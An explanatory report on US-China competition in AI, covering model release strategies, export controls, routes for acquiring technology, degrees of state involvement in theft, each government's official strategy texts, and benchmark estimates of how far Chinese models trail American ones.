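# US-China competition over AI and the evidence of state-directed technology acquisition

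## What the two countries compete for and what can be taken

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and each government treats advanced AI as a source of economic and military power. They compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also compete over the chips that train and run those models, and over whose models other countries adopt. American officials and companies accuse Chinese actors of taking American technology, in some cases for the Chinese state. Judging that accusation requires establishing what was taken and for whom.

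### The two industries

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on a widely used index, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese ones. Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models some months behind.

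The two industries also release their models differently. A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, meaning that they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat product or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download these open-weight models, run them and train them further, and the developer cannot take them back.

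Giving away an expensive model can make commercial sense. Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that open weights let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, so its use can grow well beyond what Moonshot's servers can support. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gives a different motive, providing cheap and advanced tools to less developed nations, in an article carried by Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua also cites a figure from Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for sharing models, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, and the figure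 excludes closed models. Still, Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models.

Openness also makes the question of theft lopsided. An American company that wants to study Kimi K3 can download it, whereas a Chinese company that wants Claude's weights has no lawful way to get them. (Published weights do not bring the training data or the training method with them, so Chinese developers have secrets too.)

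Both industries run on the same kind of hardware. The American companies Nvidia and AMD, its smaller rival, design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's. Chipmakers need tools from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. China's main domestic alternatives are Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips. At the end of 2025, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* rated Huawei's chips as behind Nvidia's in absolute performance but increasingly serviceable. DeepSeek has since begun moving its software onto Huawei's chips.

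### Five things worth taking

Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she listed what a rival could take: AI models and the algorithms, data and hardware that go into them. She discussed model outputs separately, because a competitor can also train on those.

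She ranks model weights first. The file for a leading model probably runs to several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to steal. An intruder could copy it over the company's network, or an employee with access could take it. Whoever obtains the weights gets the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can modify the model or build on it. They would still need chips to run it, and the weights lose value as newer models appear.

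Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models, including the architecture, the sequence of training steps, practical tricks, and untried ideas. A secret may fit in a single sentence and can leave a company in an internal document or a chat message. Toner points out that researchers also frequently carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. This is hard to police because hiring a rival's researcher is ordinary business, and the line between her skill and her old employer's secret is unclear. A company that learns a secret can skip failed experiments, but it must still do the training itself.

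Most training data is text scraped from the internet, which a competitor can gather for itself. The rest is costly and consists of examples that people wrote for particular tasks and human judgements about which of two answers is better. These can leak from the developer or from an outside supplier. Toner cites Mercor, a data supplier to leading American companies, from which hackers took four terabytes in spring 2026. Anyone who obtains them can train on material that somebody else paid to produce.

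A competitor can get a model's outputs without a break-in, because the company sends them to its customers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat distillation by a competitor as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Toner thinks it could also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets where it recreates a rival's training data. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, but it cannot yield the whole model. In Toner's view, public information is not enough to determine how much it has helped Chinese companies.

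A thief can steal a chip's design, or a buyer can obtain the finished chip. An engineer can copy design files, but Toner considers them of limited use to anyone without access to leading-edge factories, and TSMC operates the overwhelming majority of those. Finished chips are more useful because their holder can train its own models without any American secrets. They reach China unlawfully through chip diversion, in which a middleman buys controlled chips and passes them to a buyer or country that is not allowed to receive them.

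Chinese companies have also rented access to chips they could not buy. A 2023 US rule barred chip exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre in, for example, Malaysia that sold computing time to that entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then rose in China's neighbours, and how US officials now maintain that the 2023 rule has always forbidden the practice. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Renting chips openly, in the belief that the law allowed it, is a poor example of theft, regardless of its effect on the American lead.

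Toner told the senators that thieves had already taken algorithmic secrets, hardware information and training data from American firms. None of her three examples involved model weights. Only one, the conviction of a former Google engineer, involved a named Chinese national. She did not tie the other two intrusions to any country. She also warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative".

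### Export controls in late 2026

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a seller generally needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a covered chip to any of about 45 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever that company operates. The controls date from October 2022, and BIS tightened them a year later. BIS said their purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". Since January 2026 it has considered licences for two older chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case and on condition that the US government receives 25% of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell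 and Vera Rubin chips remain off limits. Between December 2025 and May 2026 officials approved about 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, The Straits Times reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). It is unclear how many reached China, and in November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping them. Since 19 November sellers have also needed a licence to supply data centres anywhere that rent Chinese companies computing power above a threshold equal to roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. Congress may go further. In early December leaders were attaching three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, one would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, and one would press allies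 to match US limits on chipmaking tools.

Many lawmakers think restricted chips still reach China despite the export controls. The main argument against the controls themselves is that they protect Huawei by keeping Nvidia out of its home market, which gives Huawei sales it can use to improve its chips. A commentary in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, calls this the strongest argument against the hawks, and similar reasoning seems to have led the Trump administration to permit H200 sales. Beijing's behaviour lends the argument some support. Chinese regulators reportedly discussed capping H200 imports and tying them to purchases of Chinese chips, which suggests that they care enough about a domestic chip industry to limit American supply themselves.

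The November rule also removed an export control on model weights, part of a January 2025 regulation that Washington had never enforced (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The companies' own security and criminal law are therefore the main protections against theft of model weights, the asset that Toner ranks highest.

### Degrees of state involvement

"China stole it" can mean that a ministry ordered the theft or merely that the thief was Chinese. Analysts of cyberattacks have faced the same ambiguity. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argued that they had become fixated on tracing the attacking machines, when policymakers may find it more useful to know who is to blame than who did it. He proposed a spectrum of state responsibility that covers attacks governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. His technical premise is now dated because the most advanced states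 can usually identify the machines. Finding the persons or states legally responsible is still hard, according to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*.

Healey wanted to hold nations responsible for major attacks that their citizens conduct or that start on their territory. Applied to technology, that standard would count every Chinese engineer with a stolen file against Beijing, so the scale needs steps for people who act on their own account. Suppose that an engineer at Larkspur, an invented American AI company, copies the training recipe for its newest model, and that a start-up in Chengdu later uses it. There are five possible stories behind this:

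- Directed: a state organ orders or tasks the act. An intelligence officer tells the engineer which files to copy and pays her for them.
- Sponsored: the state helps without giving orders. A city fund finances the start-up, and its officials know that the founder intends to bring Larkspur's recipe with her.
- Knowingly tolerated: officials find out and let it pass. An inspector comes across the recipe at the start-up and closes the file.
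- Aligned with state aims but private: the engineer reads that Beijing wants stronger domestic models, founds the start-up with the recipe, and cites the national plan in a grant application. No official knows about the copying.
- Unconnected: she has debts, and the start-up pays well. Government plans play no part in what either of them does.

Larkspur's security team might see the same thing in all five cases, an employee downloading files she had no reason to open. Distinguishing the cases requires evidence about payments, messages and what officials knew, most of which is in China.

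"State-directed" describes only the intelligence officer's case. "State-linked" is broader and covers any connection to a government, including direction, funding, knowing tolerance or an attempt to win its favour. It would include the engineer with the grant application, but not an engineer who merely works in a field that Beijing likes.

The distinction has legal consequences. Under international law a state is responsible only for acts attributable to it, as Finlay and Payne explain in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*. That would exclude the last two Larkspur stories, while sponsorship and tolerance would be open to argument. Even proof that a state directed an operation may not establish a breach. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that customary law does not prohibit espionage as such, a point that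 interface's *Cyber red flags* discusses. Prosecutors using the US Economic Espionage Act, by contrast, do not have to prove that a government ordered the theft. The Act has one offence for stealing trade secrets with the intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and another for ordinary commercial theft.

Sanctions can rest on a much weaker connection, and American agencies do not always act on the same one. The Pentagon put the technology company Tencent on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in January 2025. Inclusion is based on a company's ties and is not evidence that it stole anything. The Commerce Department later cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 AI chips, as Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

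The degree of state involvement determines what Washington can sensibly ask of Beijing. If Beijing runs an operation, Washington can ask it to stop. If Beijing only tolerates one, Washington can ask it to enforce the law against the Chinese company, and if the state has no connection to the case, it can ask for ordinary police cooperation. Misjudging the state's role in public does harm. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), in a joint US-Chinese study, found that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution (the judgement, with a stated confidence, of who carried out an act) were increasingly damaging relations.

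Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this scale. Prosecutors can obtain bank records and messages, so a trial may reveal who paid an engineer, but only when investigators have caught and charged someone. An AI company can use its logs to tie requests to accounts, but can seldom identify who gave the instructions. Security firms and intelligence agencies publish judgements about who was behind an intrusion, but often withhold much of the evidence they relied on. Government plans are good evidence of what a state wants but weak evidence that it ordered a particular theft. Surveys and case counts help estimate how common such acts are, but they cover only what their compilers could see. Test scores can show how far apart the two countries' models are, but not how the trailing side caught up. The evidence on a separate question, how the rivalry affects cooperation on AI safety,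 consists of formal models of races and the record of what the two governments have agreed.

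## How each government describes the contest: official texts

Both governments describe what they want from AI in published strategies, laws, trade rules and speeches. These texts cover declared aims and legal powers, but not secret programmes or instructions to spies, which no government publishes. American officials write openly about a race their country has to win. Chinese officials write more about catching up, relying on their own technology and using AI throughout the economy, though they also want to lead the world.

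### The American case for winning

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, security professionals and academics, delivered its final report to Congress in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They wanted to win for economic and military reasons, but also for political ones. They pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression and called the competition a contest of values. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission thought the United States could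 compete without ending joint research or stopping all trade in technology.

Washington went further in October 2022, when BIS announced the chip controls and said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to commit human rights abuses. Those reasons concern particular uses, but a few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader one. He said in a speech that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim implies holding back Chinese industry as a whole, which is what Beijing accuses Washington of doing. American officials answer that they cannot separate the two aims, because China's civilian companies also supply its armed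 forces.

The Trump administration dropped most of the qualifications in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints long extracts, with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", which it compares with the space race. It defines winning largely in commercial terms. It says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. A nearly identical sentence on the government's *AI Action Plan* website has "security" in place of "military". To win, the White House wants faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and allies who build on American chips and models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that public talk of dominance does not help to win over such allies, because foreign governments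 already worry about depending on American technology.

The White House plan recommends that US agencies prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security, most obviously China's. This gives Chinese developers reason to expect American spying. American officials have long distinguished between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing technology to benefit one's own companies, and the recommendation covers only monitoring.

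In 2026 Trump has continued to describe AI as a contest to be won. In Ireland on 13 September he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The phrase does not specify what the winner would gain. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he spoke of "super intelligence" and rejected "globalist regulation" of it. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) describes "super intelligence" as the administration's preferred term for AI in general, so Trump's use of it is not evidence of a plan to build what researchers normally mean by the term, a system far more capable than any human.

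A finished text also hides the arguments behind it. The Trump administration was divided over the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for action for months while other advisers, sceptical of commercial warfare with Beijing, slowed it down. He got his way only hours before he and Trump left for Asia. Outsiders know far less about similar arguments in Beijing, so it is easy to mistake a Chinese plan for the view of everyone in the Chinese government.

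### What Beijing says it wants

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, nearly four years before the American commission reported. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the text in English. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners gave reasons that officials in Washington would have recognized. They called AI a new focus of international competition and an engine of economic growth, and they thought China needed it to protect national security. They also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other areas, and had far too few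 top researchers.

The plan's remedies are lawful. They include research money, training, open-source sharing and, for technology from abroad, help for Chinese companies that want to buy foreign firms or open laboratories overseas. Anyone who suspects the Chinese state of organising theft can still point to the list of what China lacks, because it shows what the government would like to obtain. The plan creates a motive for theft and the prospect of a reward, but it contains no order to steal.

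Such a plan does not itself show how far people act on it. European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions*, a notice from the European business lobby in China, describes State Council papers as quick to mobilise local governments and private companies, but no guarantee of success. Private investment was already surging in 2017 alongside the new official interest, according to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). A founder who cites the plan in a grant application may therefore be following the state's direction, or may only want its funding.

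The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about the use of AI. Its main targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. On 12 March 2026, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved a five-year plan for 2026–2030 that includes the initiative, Xinhua reported. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, has published a translation of the plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Its box on AI Plus covers practical uses, including power grid regulation, crop breeding, AI-equipped phones, learning companions for pupils and diagnosis in local clinics.

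The same plan also says that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever, and it seeks the "strategic initiative" for China in "fierce international competition". It calls for bigger national computing hubs, feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and, in direct response to the export controls, a hardware and software system that China itself controls. It also proposes an immigration system for high-technology talent and better support for researchers whom China recruits from overseas.

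Translation and paraphrase can make these texts sound more or less aggressive. EUCLERA describes China as seeking to "seize strategic advantages" in industrial uses of AI, while Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, quotes the plan in English as proposing to "gain the edge in AI applications". The European Chamber restated the 2017 goal of becoming the "primary AI innovation center" as becoming the "dominant global player". Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) said the new plan framed technological dominance as a core national security goal. None of these readings is absurd, but an American official who sees only the strongest English version will think the two countries' aims are more alike than they are. The plans are also firmer in some parts than in others. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, finds the framework for 2026–2030 "sturdy in some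 respects and frail, even non-existent, in others".

Beijing's texts for foreign readers differ from its domestic ones by stressing cooperation. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan came out. Its 13 points include shared standards, open-source development, safety work and help for developing countries, with a large role for the United Nations. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later, Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Sincere or not, the message suits a country that trails at the frontier and gives most of its models away. China gives up less by sharing than the United States would, so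 Xi's words are weak evidence of whether he would share a lead if China had one.

### Military reasons on both sides

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and facilities in both directions between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. The 2017 AI plan devotes a section to it. It calls for regular contact between universities, companies and the arms industry, for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for civilian researchers to take on major defence projects.

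The 2026 plan covers much the same subject in a chapter with a blander title, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". The chapter calls for a better channel for the military to adopt frontier civilian technology, compatible civilian and military standards, and major infrastructure that meets defence requirements. Another chapter calls for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces".

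American officials cite military-civil fusion to justify broad controls, reasoning that no Chinese buyer of an AI chip is purely civilian if any civilian laboratory may pass its work to the army. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai objected in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Washington tended to treat an ambition as an accomplished fact. The 2026 plan gives them some support, because eleven years after Xi adopted the strategy, his planners still write about improving the channel and getting the civilian and military sides to work together. The texts show that the Chinese state wants civilian AI for its armed forces and is building the means to get it, but they don't show that a given company has handed anything over.

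In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to make the US military an "AI-first" force. It ordered seven lead projects. One would use AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a third would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models. The memo requires suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. It also directs officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that a company's usage rules cannot limit what the military does with its model.

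In a passage important for AI safety, the memo directs the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what its developers and users intend. The memo refers to adversaries and an "AI arms race" without naming China. It also mentions special initiatives in classified annexes, so the public text is incomplete, as any country's public strategy may be.

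The Pentagon's adoption of AI has also lagged behind American ambitions. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. They describe the planned use of xAI's Grok on classified networks as part of the remedy.

The two states enlist companies differently. Washington mainly offers contracts, which a company can refuse, though it may face consequences. Beijing can also offer contracts, but its ruling party has a presence inside many firms, and fewer courts are willing to block it. The gap has narrowed somewhat. Amar Ujala's *ट्रंप का नया दांव* (November 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions". They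 could expect faster export licences, official backing abroad and access to federal funding schemes. These companies would count as state-linked under the definition that includes state funding, so the label alone establishes little.

### The duty to assist Chinese intelligence

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 comes up in most arguments about whether Chinese companies act for the state. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate" with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 10 lets the intelligence agencies operate both at home and abroad, and Article 14 lets them ask organisations and citizens for help.

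Many Western officials treat Article 7 as proof that any Chinese company works for the intelligence services or could quickly start to. Huawei disputed this reading when it was trying to stay in the American telecoms market. Lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm it had hired, told the US Federal Communications Commission in 2018 that Chinese law did not empower the authorities to make manufacturers plant back doors in equipment. Those who agree with the lawyers can also cite Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations.

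Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued in 2019 that Huawei's lawyers had answered the wrong question, because a company that refused a request from the party-state could not count on a court to protect it, whatever the statutes provided. Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese law at Yale, also played down the text in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024), but he was criticizing Western commentators, who he argued make too much of it.

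If they are right, Article 7 matters less than either side in the Huawei dispute supposed. Repealing it would not make Chinese companies independent, and its existence does not show that any company has received a demand. In the invented case of the engineer who carried Larkspur's training recipe to a start-up in Chengdu, Article 7 would give an intelligence officer grounds for demanding the recipe from the start-up, but it would not be evidence that any officer had done so. To call the case state-directed, an investigator would need the demand itself or a witness to it, and proof that it came before the theft.

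The secrecy clause, however, would require a company to hide any demand it received, so a company's denial is worth little. Outsiders know that the power exists but have no public record of its use. That is a reasonable ground for keeping Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks, which requires only a judgement about risk, but an accusation of directed theft requires evidence that it happened.

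American law also gives the government compulsory powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it order communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, and requires them to keep the collection secret. A US court reviews the procedures each year and companies can challenge orders there, whereas Chinese firms have no comparable protection.

### Keeping people and companies in China

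Beijing also tries to stop its own AI technology from leaving China. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the US business of its video app TikTok, the Commerce Ministry added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports. ByteDance then needed a Chinese licence to include its algorithm in a sale. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

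The clearest case is Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user). Its Chinese founders moved the company's base to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In January, China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Beijing had blocked the purchase by the Trump–Xi summit in May, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24.

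When Beijing blocked the sale of Manus to Meta, it publicly used state power over a named AI company. Article 7 provides no such example. The decision shows that Beijing claims a say over technology that Chinese founders have already taken abroad, but not that it directed what Manus built or where the company got its ideas. American policy is closely parallel, since Washington also decides which technology may leave the country and who may buy it. Both governments fear losing AI technology to the other, and China's fear weakens the view that only one side has anything to lose.

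### Is it a race to human-level AI?

Calling the contest a "race" implies that both countries have the same goal, which many Americans take to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The first country to build AGI might use it to speed up further research and gain a lead that the other could never close. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

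Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the two countries compete, but he does not find good evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI or superintelligence. He also worries that Americans who act on the belief that it is could bring about the race they fear.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains why a government might reasonably care more about adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and gained more from it because it had a large supply of ordinary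 engineers who could put the technology to work. On this theory, AI Plus is itself an attempt to gain power. Ding doubts China's chances, however, because he finds that it spreads new technology less well than its research record suggests.

The documents fit the adoption view fairly well. AI Plus sets targets for use, and none of the Chinese plans gives a date for human-level AI. The American Action Plan defines victory as having the largest AI ecosystem and names slow adoption by large organisations as the main bottleneck, so it is not a blueprint for AGI either. Officials in both capitals want their hospitals and factories to use more AI, and the passages on this give little sign of a race between the two countries.

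People who think that China is racing can point to official statements. In the 2026 plan, Chinese officials call for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, stressed the development of "general AI". The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the sentence in the plan also covers AI agents, robots and swarms. The statements show official interest, but it is unclear which meaning officials intend, and they give no deadline.

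A better reply is that some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described it as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said much the same of his. A state that can call on its companies may not need an AGI project of its own. Beijing may also emphasise adoption out of necessity, since a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips has good reason to concentrate on using the models it has. If so, its priorities might change once Chinese factories can make the chips. Public plans do not show whether Beijing emphasises adoption by choice or because it lacks chips, and they cannot rule out a secret programme. A secret programme at the frontier would probably leave traces, though, because it would need many chips, a lot of power and many well-known researchers.

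On present evidence, the adoption view better describes China's declared policy, while the race view describes what some Chinese companies are attempting. The difference affects what China would want to take. A government determined to reach human-level AI first would have most use for American model weights and algorithmic secrets. Distillation and chip diversion would be more useful to a government that wants AI in every factory and clinic, because it needs cheap models that are good enough and plenty of chips to run them.

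## How far apart the two countries are: measurements

In most estimates published in 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to eight months. To measure the gap, a tester finds an older American model that scores about the same as the best Chinese one and counts the months between the two releases. The result depends on which tests and models the tester includes and how close two scores must be to count as a match.

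### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored the same as or lower than the best Chinese model available that day, treating differences within one point as ties. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The data end in December 2025.

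Epoch's newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing the two countries because their industries release models so differently. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Epoch had earlier found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

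Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Because all these scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson re-estimated the index many times on resampled test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of those runs, a lenient threshold that favors the open model. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. A rough check also suggests that four months is low. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

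### Government tests

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI is not a neutral judge, since the White House's AI Action Plan directed it to run these tests and NIST, its parent agency, calls CAISI a key element in advancing American leadership in AI. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

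CAISI's statistical model gives each AI model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. It sets the chance of success at σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

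To reduce the risk of bias, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a somewhat smaller gap, though it measured only hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, reports tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

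The institute warned that this narrowing might not continue. In April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI did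 not estimate the lag in months, but Kimi K3 had clearly not closed the gap that opened in April.

### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.2 has the widest range of published comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives one lag for its overall ability and another for hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a third, calculated from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's own claim about coding implies a lag of two months at most.

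| Comparison | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

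Much of the spread comes from the choice between public and held-out tests. Developers can train or tune their models on a public test but not on a held-out one, because the tester keeps its questions private. On PortBench, a held-out programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Claude Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. On three public sets of school competition mathematics, all the models scored 95% or more. Those tests are now too easy to separate the leading models, so they would show almost no gap even if nobody had tuned for them.

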